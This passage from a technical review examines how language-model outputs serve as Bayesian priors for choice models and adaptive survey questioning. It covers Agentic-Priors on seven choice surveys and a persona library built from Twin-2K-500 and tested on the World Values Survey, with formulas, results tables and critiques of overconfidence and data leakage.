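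The design also gave the model's scores too much influence. GPT-4.1 was told to score typical comments between 0.10 and 0.30, around ten times the real click rate. A comment with a score of 0.20 starts at Beta(9, 33). After 40 views and one click, its estimated click rate is still 12%, while the flat prior would give 5%. This inflation matters because it differs between comments, and a comment that the model overrates keeps its advantage for longer. If the inflation were the same for every comment, it would matter little, since only the ranking decides what users see.

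For many comments that advantage never runs out, because the system updates the prior only with clicks from the last seven days. The median comment had 12 views a week, so a prior worth 40 views keeps about three-quarters of the weight. The researchers chose 40 to make the effect of the priors visible in the experiment, and did not tune it for regular use.

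## Trade-offs stated by a model as a prior for seven choice surveys

Agentic-Priors builds its prior from trade-offs that a language model states, such as what a traveller would pay to save an hour, instead of from simulated choices. This takes one model call per user, while the bandits initialized with simulated choices needed thousands. Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven surveys. Before the first choice, its prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than a prior with no information, but a model fitted to a few dozen real people usually did better.

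### From francs per hour to a weight per minute

A logit weight has no natural units, so it is harder to reason about than an amount of money. A weight of −0.024 per minute, for example, means little without the weight on price, so a model asked for it directly has no reference point for the number.

One could also infer the amount from simulated choices, but the result depends heavily on the options shown. In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) had GPT-4o rank 13 ways of making a drive that differed in toll, travel time and whether trucks were on the road. With the tolls from an earlier study of people, its average value of time was $7.92 an hour, inside the human range of $6.02 to $10.56. The researchers then raised the tolls, which increased the average price of an hour saved from $6.60 to $48.50. For a simulated traveller earning $25 an hour, their fitted equations imply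 that the value of time rose from about $8 to about $40. Estimates from people also rise with the prices on offer, but the close match holds only for the original tolls.

Agentic-Priors converts each stated amount into a weight as follows:

β_k = δ_k · c · (a_k / u_k) · (s_k / s_price)

Here a_k is the amount the model states for attribute k, and u_k converts its units, for example from hours to minutes. The sign δ_k is −1 if the amount is for a reduction, such as a shorter journey, and +1 otherwise. The terms s_k and s_price are the standard deviations of the attribute and the price across the options in the survey. The constant c is the utility of a one-standard-deviation change in price. The researchers set c to 1, so the price weight is always −1.

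One of the prompts describes a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes second class and pays her own fare. She is a respondent in a survey about Swissmetro, a proposed underground magnetic railway between Switzerland's main cities (Bierlaire, Axhausen and Abay, 2001, *The acceptance of modal innovation*). Suppose the model's answer is that she would pay 72 francs to save an hour. This is realistic, since the weights fitted to real respondents in *Rethinking travel behavior modeling representations through embeddings* (2019) imply 54 to 76 francs, depending on the mode of transport. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 50 francs for fares and 60 minutes for travel times.

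A value of 72 francs per hour is 1.2 francs per minute. The standard deviations are 60 minutes for time and 50 francs for price, so with a price weight of −1 per standard deviation, the time weight is −1.2 × 60/50 = −1.44. In ordinary units, the weights are −0.024 per minute and −0.02 per franc.

Only the ratio of the two weights comes from the model. The constant c, which is the same for every traveller, sets their overall size, which represents how reliably people act on their preferences. Each weight has a standard deviation of 1, and the weights are uncorrelated. This prior is so broad that it gives a 16% chance that the woman prefers higher fares to lower ones.

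### One observed choice

Suppose the woman has no car and chooses between an ordinary train and a Swissmetro that is 60 minutes faster but costs 50 francs more. This example leaves out the full model's weights for liking one mode more than another. At the centre of the prior, Swissmetro's advantage in utility is 1.44 − 1.00 = 0.44, so the logit formula gives a 61% probability that she chooses it. Averaging over all the weights the prior allows lowers this to 58%.

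She takes the train. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of weight pairs that heavily penalize high fares and lowers that of pairs that heavily penalize long journeys. The average weights move to −0.017 per minute and −0.028 per franc, so her estimated value of time falls from 72 francs an hour to about 36. If she faced the same choice again, her predicted probability of choosing Swissmetro would be 42%.

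The posterior distribution has no simple formula, even in such a small example. The usual solution is to draw a large sample of weights from the posterior by simulation and average over the sample, as Bierlaire (2025) explains in *Bayesian Estimation for Discrete Choice Models*.

### The methods it competed with

The simplest alternative is an uninformed prior with the same spread and a mean of zero for every weight. It does not include even the assumption that people prefer lower prices.

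Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) developed the closest earlier method, *AutoElicit*, for linear models in medicine. They paraphrased a task description into 100 versions and used each one to prompt a model for the mean and standard deviation of every weight. The prior is a mixture of the 100 resulting normal distributions. In a study of people with dementia, the prior helped predict urinary tract infections from home sensors. With about 15 labelled examples, its predictions were as accurate as those from an uninformed prior 220 days later in the study.

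To apply AutoElicit to choices, Arcanjo and colleagues replaced each mixture with a single normal distribution of the same mean and variance. As in the original code, they gave the intercepts a fixed prior centred on zero. In a choice model, the intercepts are preferences for one kind of option in itself, such as cycling over walking, so the fixed prior puts AutoElicit at a disadvantage in some surveys.

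In-context prediction uses no choice model. The language model takes the person's details and past choices and outputs a probability for each option in the next task. Capstick and colleagues give a reason to doubt that such predictions improve properly as choices accumulate. They worked out which weights would explain GPT-3.5's predictions before and after it was given examples. The weights changed roughly as Bayes' rule would require in diabetes data, but not in heart disease data.

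The strongest competitor is a hierarchical Bayes model, which learns from other people's answers to the same survey. It assumes that each person's weights come from a normal distribution with a population mean μ and covariance Σ, and estimates everything together:

P(μ, Σ, all β | choices) ∝ P(μ, Σ) · Π_i [ P(β_i | μ, Σ) · Π_t P(choice_it | β_i) ]

The product over t covers one person's choices, and the product over i covers the people. The more tasks someone answered, the more their estimate depends on their own choices and the less on the population mean. Train (2010), in *Bayesian Procedures*, traces the approach to papers from the 1990s. For a new user, the fitted normal distribution serves as the prior. Similarly, *Personalized and situation-aware multimodal route recommendations* (2016), a forerunner of Agentic-Priors, assigned each new traveller to one of a few profiles, started from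 preferences typical of that profile, and updated them by Bayesian learning. Both methods need a survey of comparable people, which a new service does not have.

### Accuracy before the first choice

Besides Swissmetro, the surveys cover everyday trips in London, new cars in the United States and in China, electric cars, beer and credit cards. Arcanjo and colleagues set aside 100 people from each survey and fitted the hierarchical model to the rest. For each person set aside, they held out three tasks for scoring and revealed the others one at a time, repeating this with five random orders.

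The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly before seeing any of the person's choices. Every method except the uninformed prior received the person's recorded details.

| Survey | Uninformed | AutoElicit | In-context | Agentic-Priors | Hierarchical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 25.8 | 68.5 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 45.7 | 44.1 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
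| Cars, US | 33.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.7 | 41.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric cars | 48.5 | 41.1 | 49.4 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 35.3 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.7 | 56.1 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

Agentic-Priors significantly beat the uninformed prior on all seven surveys. It also beat AutoElicit on London trips, electric cars and beer. AutoElicit was significantly more accurate than Agentic-Priors only on Swissmetro, and only in its original form, which gives everyone the same prior. That form scored 69.3%. In-context prediction was never significantly better than Agentic-Priors and was 18 points worse on London trips.

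The largest gains partly reflect a weak baseline. On Swissmetro and London trips, the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing, which would score 35% and 25%. This prior averages over weights centred on zero, which favours options with extreme attributes, such as a very long or very expensive journey. Compared with guessing, the gains are about 28 and 37 points, rather than 37 and 40.

Some of the improvement also comes from the formula, which sets the price weight to −1 in the six surveys with prices, whatever the model answers. A prior with that price weight and zeros elsewhere would show how much the stated trade-offs add, but the researchers did not include one.

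Log-loss improved much less on some surveys, falling from 0.697 to 0.689 for electric cars and from 0.693 to 0.672 for credit cards. The prior often picked the right option without giving it a much higher probability than the other.

### How many surveyed people the prior is worth

To measure the prior's value, Arcanjo and colleagues fitted the hierarchical model to random surveys of 2 to 400 people and found the survey size at which the model began to outperform Agentic-Priors.

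| Survey | People, by log-loss | People, by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 10 | 6 |
| London trips | 18 | fewer than 6 |
| Cars, US | 7 | fewer than 2 |
| Cars, China | 6 | 3 |
| Electric cars | 18 | fewer than 3 |
| Beer | 38 | 65 |
| Credit cards | 12 | 4 |

The prior is worth roughly as much as data from 6 to 40 people when measured by log-loss. Measured by accuracy, it is worth at most about 6 people on every survey except the beer survey, where the 95% interval is 19 to 432 people. Each person answered several tasks, so 10 Swissmetro travellers supply 90 choices and 38 beer shoppers supply about 300.

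The two columns differ because even a tiny survey can show which options people prefer, but the model fitted to it is often badly overconfident, and only log-loss penalizes overconfidence. The log-loss figures therefore depend partly on how badly the hierarchical model handles tiny samples. For Chinese cars, the prior is nominally worth six people even though its log-loss is worse than that of the uninformed prior. An analyst who fitted small surveys more cautiously might need fewer people to match the prior.

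Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) found a similarly small number for a different kind of question in *OpenEstimate*. They asked language models for probability distributions over 178 statistics from health, labour and company data, such as the average weight of US adults with a particular set of conditions. The stated priors were about as informative as data from five randomly sampled people or companies. They were more useful when combined with data. For OpenAI's o4-mini, adding 5 to 30 real observations to the stated prior gave a better estimate than adding them to a flat prior in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the subject and sample size.

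### Knowledge of the task and of the person

The prior kept most of its value when Arcanjo and colleagues replaced personal details with a generic description, such as "a Swiss intercity traveller". The generic prior gave 30 of the 37 points gained over the uninformed prior on Swissmetro, and 25 of the 40 on London trips. On US cars, it scored 56.5%, compared with 52.3% with personal details, though the difference was not significant. Measured by log-loss, the generic and personal priors were worth about the same number of surveyed people on every survey except Swissmetro (6 for the generic prior, 10 for the personal one) and beer (22 and 38).

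The details that helped were directly related to the choice. The London profiles included driving licences, household cars and free travel passes, which strongly influence how someone travels. The beer profiles recorded how often the person bought beer, which in one case was never. For credit cards, the profiles gave only a customer's age, gender and income, and the model's accuracy fell by a significant 3.2 points.

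This is partly a limit of the surveys. Even the hierarchical model, which could learn from real answers how each detail relates to choices, gained less than 2 points from the details on every survey except London trips and beer. However, the details lowered the language model's score on credit cards but not the hierarchical model's, which suggests that the language model also inferred too much from demographics.

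Yan and colleagues found the opposite error in GPT-4o, which underweighted income. A simulated driver earning $50 an hour valued time only 30% more than one earning $15. People's value of time rises more steeply with income and also depends more on the purpose of the trip. The average across simulated drivers was realistic, but simulated low earners valued their time at 45% of their wage, well above the human range of 14% to 26%.

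### Ranges that were too narrow

A prior also needs a measure of uncertainty. Arcanjo and colleagues asked the model for a plausible range around each amount and used the width of that range as the measure. On Swissmetro, the resulting prior was so narrow that people's choices hardly changed it. After six observed choices, its log-loss improved only from 0.883 to 0.842, while that of the broad prior with a fixed spread improved from 0.853 to 0.624. The researchers had to widen the stated ranges about 16-fold before the narrow prior learned as fast as the broad one.

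With the broad prior, the woman's one choice to take the train halved the estimated value of time. If the prior's spread were one-sixteenth as wide, the same choice would lower the estimate only from 72 francs to 71.7.

Asking the model repeatedly did not give a usable spread either. Eight answers about the same traveller varied far less than answers from real travellers with that description would, because the variation came from randomness in text generation. But the narrow prior built from those eight answers predicted first choices better than the broad one (70.1% correct against 62.5%), and the broad prior caught up only after about six choices. A service that makes one or two recommendations to each customer might therefore do better with the narrow prior, while one that learns from many choices needs the broad prior.

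AutoElicit takes its uncertainty from the model's statements and has the same weakness. In its original form, it was more accurate than the uninformed prior on five of the seven surveys but had a worse log-loss on six. For electric cars, its log-loss was 1.28, compared with 0.70 for the uninformed prior.

A fixed correction for overconfidence is unlikely to work everywhere. Renda and colleagues found that models were overconfident about company finance and health but underconfident about salaries. More confident estimates were not reliably more accurate, and changing the prompt or other settings made little difference. The 16-fold figure comes from one language model and one survey.

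### Wrong trade-offs, then slow learning

Before a respondent makes the first choice, the prior's main weakness is its stated trade-offs. Arcanjo and colleagues showed this by swapping parts between their prior, Agentic-Priors, and the hierarchical model. Giving Agentic-Priors the spread estimated from real people changed its accuracy by at most 2 points on any survey, and the hierarchical model kept nearly all of its lead when it used the simple spread from Agentic-Priors.

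The spread becomes important once respondents start making choices. The hierarchical model estimates which preferences vary most between people and which go together, so a single choice can help estimate several weights. If customers who want a low interest rate also tend to want a low annual fee, a choice that reveals one preference also shifts the estimate of the other. Agentic-Priors assumes no such links. After 11 choices between credit cards, its accuracy was 70.9%. With the spread from the hierarchical model, it reached 77.5%, close to the full hierarchical model's 77.9%.

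By then, Agentic-Priors had lost much of its original advantage. On London trips, electric cars and beer, the uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after one observed choice. On Swissmetro, US cars and credit cards, Agentic-Priors stayed 2 to 4 points ahead to the end.

The researchers also tested whether the model's trade-offs remain useful when a small survey is available. They combined the model's stated means with the spread from surveys of different sizes. By log-loss, this beat using the survey's own mean only for electric cars with 10 people and for beer with up to 15. With 25 or more people, the survey's mean was as good or better in every case. None of the tests treated the stated trade-offs as a prior on the population mean, which would let a small survey correct them gradually instead of replacing them.

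### The same car survey in two countries

Both car datasets come from *Will subsidies drive electric vehicle adoption?* (Helveston, Liu and colleagues, 2015), which surveyed 384 American and 448 Chinese car buyers in 2012 and 2013. Each buyer chose 15 times among three cars that differed in price, engine type, running cost, acceleration, the brand's country of origin and whether the car could charge quickly. The questions were the same in both countries apart from the language, the units and some of the values shown.

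| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, uninformed prior | 33.6% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy, Agentic-Priors | 52.3% | 43.6% |
| Log-loss, uninformed prior | 1.101 | 1.100 |
| Log-loss, Agentic-Priors | 0.989 | 1.150 |
| Log-loss, Agentic-Priors without buyer details | 0.962 | 1.077 |
| Log-loss, hierarchical Bayes | 0.789 | 0.987 |

In China, the prior predicted the right car 7.3 percentage points more often than the uninformed prior but had a worse log-loss, so it must have been too confident when it was wrong. The difference in log-loss is far from significant with 100 buyers, but it contrasts with the clear improvement in the United States.

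One likely cause is the fixed price weight. Helveston and colleagues estimated a weight of −0.052 per $1,000 for American buyers and −0.033 for Chinese buyers. Given the prices in each survey, these equal about −0.65 and −0.36 per standard deviation of price, while Agentic-Priors used −1 in both countries. It therefore overstated how consistently buyers respond to price by a factor of about 1.5 in the United States and 2.8 in China. The formula scales every other weight to the price weight, so the other weights would be too large as well. The prior's broad spread makes its predictions less confident in both countries, but they remain more overconfident in China.

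Chinese respondents' choices were harder to predict by any method. On a standard measure of fit, a simple logit improved on chance by 21% in the United States and 9% in China. Survey conditions may have contributed, since the researchers interviewed people at car markets and discarded all the answers from Beijing because many looked random.

The overall size of the weights cannot be the whole explanation, because the prior without buyer details used the same price weight and did slightly better than no information. Some of the stated trade-offs were probably wrong too, since tastes differed greatly between the countries. Compared with a German brand, an American one was worth about $8,200 more to American buyers and $10,600 less to Chinese ones. Americans wanted a discount of $13,700 to accept an electric car with a 150-mile range instead of a petrol car, while Chinese buyers valued the two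 about equally.

The prompts for the car surveys did not mention the year, although those for beer and electric cars specified 2019. The Chinese car buyers were surveyed in 2012, and about two-thirds of them were choosing their first car. A model asked about a car buyer in urban China may well describe someone in the 2020s, when electric cars had become common there. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the model knows too little about China or is describing the wrong decade.

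### How far the results carry over

In six of the seven surveys, people said what they would choose in hypothetical situations, while the London data record real trips. Accuracy improved most on the London data, which is encouraging, but this is one dataset, and few products have buyers whose options are so limited by what they already own.

All seven datasets are public, so the language model may have been trained on some of them, or on papers reporting people's willingness to pay in them. Researchers have been publishing estimates from Swissmetro for over two decades. Capstick and colleagues tested their datasets for memorisation and included a private one, the dementia study, where their prior still helped. Renda and colleagues reduced the problem by asking about randomly chosen subgroups whose averages are unlikely to appear in print. Agentic-Priors has no similar safeguard, so its results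 may overstate how well the method would work for a new product that nobody has written about. Swissmetro is also not a fully independent test, because the researchers chose the width of the prior using 100 other travellers from the same survey.

Most results come from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model run in compressed form with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The researchers also tried seven other open-weight models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, on three of the surveys. Six came within 4 points of Qwen's accuracy. The seventh, Gemma 3 12B, produced implausibly large amounts of money, and its log-loss on Swissmetro was 1.95, compared with 1.09 for the uninformed prior. The researchers did not test much larger proprietary models, which might produce better trade-offs.

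## Choosing survey questions with a library of simulated people

Agentic-Priors assumes no links between a person's preferences, so knowing one preference does little to predict the others. A library of simulated people supplies those links. If a new user answers a few questions much as certain people in the library would, a system can use their answers to forecast the user's other answers. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) builds such a library from 2,058 personas and also uses it to choose the next question. On real survey respondents, choosing each question based on earlier answers gave the best forecasts after five or ten questions. From 15 questions on, a fixed list did better, and asking all 86 available questions gave worse forecasts than asking 20 well-chosen ones.

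### Where the personas come from

The personas come from the public dataset in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed US members of the online panel Prolific in early 2025. The first of four survey waves had 2,509 participants, sampled to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and 2,058 finished all four. They spent nearly two and a half hours on 500 questions, including 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive ability, and 40 on whether they would buy a product at a given price. The last wave repeated some tasks, and people's answers agreed with their earlier ones 81.7% of the time.

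Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini each profile with each of 91 questions from another survey, and asked for the probability of each of four possible answers. They instructed the model to allow for realistic uncertainty and to avoid probabilities of 0 or 1. This produced about 187,000 sets of probabilities before the first user arrived. Asking for probabilities avoids the near-identical answers that repeated sampling tends to give.

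Simulations built from these profiles match the real individuals poorly. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found an average correlation of about 0.20 between the two. The poor match matters less here than it would in a study of those individuals, because the library only has to contain patterns of answers that resemble those of new users.

### Reweighting the personas

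The method treats a new user as one of the personas without knowing which. Let p(θ) be the starting weight of persona θ, and let μ_θ,i(y) be the probability that this persona gives answer y to question i. After the user has answered some questions, Bayes' rule gives

p(θ | answers) = p(θ) · Π_i μ_θ,i(y_i) / Σ_φ [ p(φ) · Π_i μ_φ,i(y_i) ]

The denominator adds up the numerator over every persona φ. The forecast for a question x that the user has not answered is the weighted average of the personas' probabilities:

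P(x = k | answers) = Σ_θ p(θ | answers) · μ_θ,x(k)

Suppose there are two personas, A and B, with equal starting weights. A says yes to question 1 with probability 0.8 and to question 2 with probability 0.9. For B, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. Before the user answers anything, the forecast probability of a yes to question 2 is the average, 0.55. If the user says yes to question 1, A's weight rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) = 0.727, and the forecast for question 2 becomes 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.2 = 0.71. If the user says no, A's weight falls to 0.222 and the forecast to 0.36.

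With 2,058 personas, the calculation is the same and still takes a fraction of a second, without the simulation that a logit posterior needs.

### Choosing the next question

The system has a set of target questions whose answers it wants to predict but cannot ask. It measures its uncertainty about each one by entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one answer is certain and largest when all answers are equally likely. For every question it could ask next, it works out how uncertain it would be about the targets after each possible answer, and averages these results by how likely each answer is:

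score(x) = Σ_k P(x = k | answers) · Σ_z H(z | answers, x = k)

Here z runs over the target questions. The system asks the question with the lowest score, updates the weights, and repeats the calculation. Wang and colleagues call this rule greedy because it looks only one question ahead.

Suppose question 2 is the target in the two-persona example. Its entropy starts at 0.688. Asking question 1 would lower it to 0.603 after a yes and 0.651 after a no, or 0.625 on average. Asking a question that both personas answer yes with probability 0.6 would leave it at 0.688, because the answer would not help distinguish A from B.

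A non-adaptive version uses the same personas to pick one list of questions in advance for every user. Fixing the list prevents the method from tailoring questions to a user's answers, but also keeps those answers from leading to a poor choice of later questions.

### The rival: computerized adaptive testing

Many exams already choose questions this way. In computerized adaptive testing, a candidate who answers a question correctly gets a harder one next, and a candidate who gets it wrong gets an easier one. The statistical basis is item response theory, which explains all of a person's answers by one or a few hidden traits. For a question with ordered answers, one common version, the graded response model, is

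P(answer ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

In this formula, θ is the person's level of the trait, b_k is the level at which half of people answer k or higher, and a measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait. If a is 1 and b_k is 0, a person at level 0 has a 50% chance of answering k or higher, and a person at level 1 has a 73% chance. The next question in the test is the one expected to reduce uncertainty about θ the most.

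An adaptive test cannot use a new question until many people have answered it, because the question's a and b are estimated from their answers. With a persona library, adding a question takes only more calls to the language model.

### Results when the personas are right

Wang and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic users. They drew these users' answers from the personas' own probabilities, so the prior was correct by construction. They chose five target questions at random, which left 86 to ask.

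The adaptive rule reached a log-loss of 1.068 after 10 questions, better than the fixed list's 1.074 after 20. With all 86 answers, both reached 1.006, while the best of four adaptive tests ended at 1.141. The comparison with those tests means little, since the persona model had generated the data. But the experiment does show that if the prior is right, more questions always improve the forecast, and choosing them adaptively is best at every length.

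### Results on real respondents

The real answers came from the World Values Survey, which interviewed 94,728 people in 64 countries and territories between 2017 and 2022. Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024) had prepared the data as *WorldValuesBench*, a dataset for testing language models. Wang and colleagues kept the 91 questions with four ordered answers and the 88,459 people who had answered at least 80% of them. They used 70,767 people to calibrate the adaptive tests and held out the other 17,692 for scoring.

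The table shows the log-loss on the five target questions. Assigning 25% to each of the four answers would score 1.386. The last column shows results for an adaptive test with three traits, which was the strongest of the four up to 50 questions.

| Questions asked | Personas, adaptive | Personas, fixed list | Personas, random questions | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.019 | 1.039 | 1.033 | 1.044 |
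| 10 | 1.006 | 1.020 | 1.022 | 1.033 |
| 15 | 1.001 | 0.991 | 1.015 | 1.022 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 1.010 | 1.015 |
| 30 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 1.005 | 1.011 |
| 50 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.011 |
| 86 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.006 |

After 10 questions, the adaptive persona method predicted as well as the three-trait test did after all 86. The persona method beat that test at every length even with random questions, so part of its advantage comes from the personas and not from how the questions are chosen. Choosing questions adaptively saved time, since five adaptive questions predicted about as well as 12 random ones.

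According to the paper's text, 15 questions is one of the lengths at which the adaptive rule does best, but the fixed list was already ahead by then. The fixed list performed best at 20 questions and then got steadily worse.

These differences are modest. A log-loss of 0.977 means that the forecasts gave the actual answer a geometric mean probability of about 37.6%, compared with 36.9% for all 86 questions and 36.1% for five adaptive questions. The standard errors are about 0.002, which rules out chance differences between respondents as the cause. They do not account for the choice of target questions, because the researchers drew only one set of five. Individual questions matter a great deal. One randomly drawn list scored 1.037 after 30 questions and 1.012 after 50, a bigger change than the gap between the best 20 questions and all 86. With other targets, the fixed list might overtake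 the adaptive rule at a different point or not at all.

### The weights came from real people

The method produces the personas' answers without human data, but this test was not a full cold start because the main run used the 70,767 training respondents to fit the starting weights p(θ). The fitting procedure computes how well each persona matches each respondent, sets each persona's weight to its average match, and repeats these steps up to 100 times. Personas that resemble few real people end up with almost no weight.

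Wang and colleagues point out that this method fits only a single list of weights, while an adaptive test must estimate separate values for every question. But that list has 2,057 free numbers, compared with 546 for the three-trait test. The fitting formula also uses all of a respondent's answers, including those to the five target questions, so the experiment did not test how the library handles a question that nobody has answered.

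The paper omits two baselines for real respondents that would show what the language model contributed. One is the score with equal weights, which a service with no survey data would have to use. The other is the score before the first question, which would show how much the system learned from each user and how much it had already learned from the training sample.

With this much human data, an analyst could also learn the whole prior from people. *VISTA* (2026), another method for choosing questions that was tested on the World Values Survey, fits its answer models on real respondents and can stop asking questions early. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only about 12,000 parameters on complete profiles to learn which preferences go together, such as wanting detailed explanations and wanting worked examples.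 Its answers matched users' preferences better than those of an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning (80.8% against 68.5%), although the users were simulated. The learned prior accounted for most of the gain, and choosing questions adaptively saved about one question per conversation.

### Why all 86 questions did worse than 20

Once the system has asked every question, all versions of the persona method have the same answers and make the same forecasts. The choice of questions therefore cannot explain why forecasts were worse with 86 answers than with 20, so the cause must be how the method counts the answers.

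One likely cause is that the formula multiplies the probabilities together, which assumes that a persona's answers are independent. But the World Values Survey asks about confidence in several institutions, and someone who distrusts the parliament will often distrust the government for the same reason. Suppose that five questions are near-copies of question 1 in the two-persona example, and the user says yes to all five. The formula raises A's weight to 99.3%, although the five answers contain little more information than the first yes, which justified 72.7%. This problem does not arise with synthetic users, because the researchers drew each of their answers independently.

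The personas' probabilities are also further off on some questions than on others. A short list may happen to contain the questions where they are most accurate, and a longer list then adds answers that point to the wrong personas.

Wang and colleagues explain the adaptive rule's poor showing at 15 questions and beyond by early commitment. The rule settles on the wrong part of the library, then picks questions that refine the mistake. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, describe the general problem: a system that chooses its own data uses its model twice, once to select the data and once to interpret them, so a wrong model does damage at both steps. They split the squared error of a forecast into three parts:

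(f̂ − f⋆)² = (f̄ − f⋆)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f⋆)(f̂ − f̄)

Here f⋆ is the truth, f̄ is the best forecast the model could make with any weights, and f̂ is the forecast it actually makes. Suppose the true share is 0.6 and the personas' best possible forecast is 0.5. If the chosen questions lead to a forecast of 0.4, the two errors of 0.1 add up and the squared error is 0.04. If they lead to 0.6, the errors cancel and the squared error is zero. Tang and colleagues therefore choose questions that are informative, resemble the ones to be predicted, and help offset the model's known errors. In their tests, this worked better than choosing questions for information alone.

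The persona results only partly fit the early-commitment account. If the adaptive rule had been badly misled, it might have done worse than random questions, but it never did. After 20 questions its log-loss was 0.999, almost exactly the same as with all 86 answers, so it seems to have quickly arrived at the predictions the model would make from the full questionnaire. Those predictions were the best available for synthetic users but not for real people.

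### How overconfident personas lock in a mistake

Early commitment is much riskier when the personas are too sure of their answers. Suppose A and B say yes to question 1 with probability 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.8 and 0.3. The user resembles B but misreads the question and says yes. A's weight rises to 0.99, and the forecast for question 2 becomes 0.89, although it should be 0.2 for this user. With the original personas, the same mistake would have raised the forecast only to 0.71.

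Now suppose the user says no to a third question, which A and B would answer yes to at the original rates of 0.8 and 0.3. With the original personas, this answer lowers A's weight to 0.43 and puts B back in front. With the overconfident personas, A's weight stays at 0.97, and B takes the lead only after four such answers.

The mistake also makes the system unlikely to ask those four questions. After the slip, asking the third question would reduce the expected entropy of question 2 by 0.051 with the original personas, but by only 0.0004 with the overconfident ones. The rule therefore ranks the third question below almost any other question that is still informative, even though its answer could expose the error.

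Exams have the same weakness. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, showed that early mistakes can leave able students with scores well below their ability, even in an adaptive test of 45 questions. *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* describes one remedy, which is to allow for a small chance that even the most able candidates make an error, so that the estimate recovers faster. Telling GPT-5-mini to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 serves the same purpose.

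### Fewer personas, single answers and temperature

Wang and colleagues varied the library in three ways and scored each version on a smaller sample of real respondents. They merged similar personas into 200 or 50 groups. They replaced each persona's stated probabilities with 70% or 90% for its most likely answer and divided the rest equally among the other answers. They also changed the temperature, which makes the probabilities more or less concentrated on the most likely answers. For example, a temperature of 0.5 changes probabilities of 60, 20, 10 and 10% to 86, 10, 2 and 2%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 42, 24, 17 and 17%.

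| Library | Fixed, 5 questions | Adaptive, 5 | Fixed, 20 | Adaptive, 20 | All 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.022 | 1.003 | 0.962 | 0.984 | 0.979 |
| 200 groups | 1.022 | 1.004 | 0.963 | 0.986 | 0.976 |
| 50 groups | 1.023 | 1.012 | 0.977 | 0.990 | 0.977 |
| Single answer at 70% | 1.080 | 1.065 | 1.106 | 1.121 | 1.168 |
| Single answer at 90% | 1.029 | 1.218 | 1.291 | 1.399 | 1.472 |
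| Sharper (0.5) | 1.005 | 1.052 | 1.021 | 1.094 | 1.085 |
| Softer (2) | 1.097 | 1.098 | 1.074 | 1.078 | 1.069 |

Two hundred groups did as well as the full library, so the paper could also have compared the library with a latent class model, which sorts people into groups and estimates each group's answers from the survey itself. The 70,767 training respondents would be plenty for 200 groups.

The single answers at 90% give the clearest evidence that a wrong prior affects which questions are chosen. With the same personas, the fixed list scored 1.029 after five questions, and the adaptive rule scored worse, at 1.218. By 20 questions, the adaptive rule was doing worse than giving every answer 25%. Sharpening the probabilities had a similar effect, improving the fixed list's score at five questions but worsening the adaptive rule's.

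Wang and colleagues conclude from the temperature results that the model's probabilities are already well calibrated for choosing questions. Two rather extreme settings can't establish this, since a temperature of 0.8 or 1.3 might have done better. Temperature also changes both the strength of each update and the confidence of the final forecast. If the method counts related answers too heavily, the natural remedy is to weaken only the updates, which the researchers did not try. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) notes that several recent methods replace the standard posterior with a more cautious one. It criticizes these methods as improvised and instead proposes choosing questions for the worst case among plausible models.

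### American personas for a worldwide survey

Every profile in the library describes someone living in the United States, while the test respondents came from all over the world. Fitting can give more weight to the personas whose answers look most like those of people elsewhere, but it cannot change what any persona would answer. Each forecast is a weighted average, so it cannot be more extreme than the most extreme persona's answer. If no persona gives "very important" a probability above 60%, the forecast cannot exceed 60%, even for a country where nearly everyone gives that answer. The weights also cannot create a combination of views that no persona holds.

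Research suggests that the country in a simulated respondent's profile matters a great deal. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Chuyao Wang (2026) simulated respondents from 30 European countries with two small open-weight models. When profiles included only basic demographics, the simulated country averages were unrelated to the real ones (a median correlation of −0.03 across questions). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, and adding more personal details didn't consistently improve it. A library in which everyone is American holds country constant.

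Profiles that describe a person's values may depend less on nationality. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned World Values Survey answers into personas, short descriptions of what each respondent believes. Adding nationality made only a modest difference to these personas but greatly improved purely demographic profiles. The Twin-2K-500 profiles include a lot about personality and values, which may be why they were useful abroad at all. But Abels and colleagues drew their personas from the country they were simulating, and the personas helped most for countries such as Ghana that models usually represent badly.

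On average, the American library was flexible enough to beat adaptive tests calibrated on the worldwide sample. But Wang, Wu and Zeevi do not report results by country, so the forecasts could be good for people who resemble Americans and poor for others. They acknowledge that the method will predict badly for groups missing from the library. They also used one set of weights for all 64 countries and territories, even though fitting a set takes about four minutes on a laptop and researchers usually know which country a respondent is in.

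## Willingness to pay, purchase intent and design choices for consumer products

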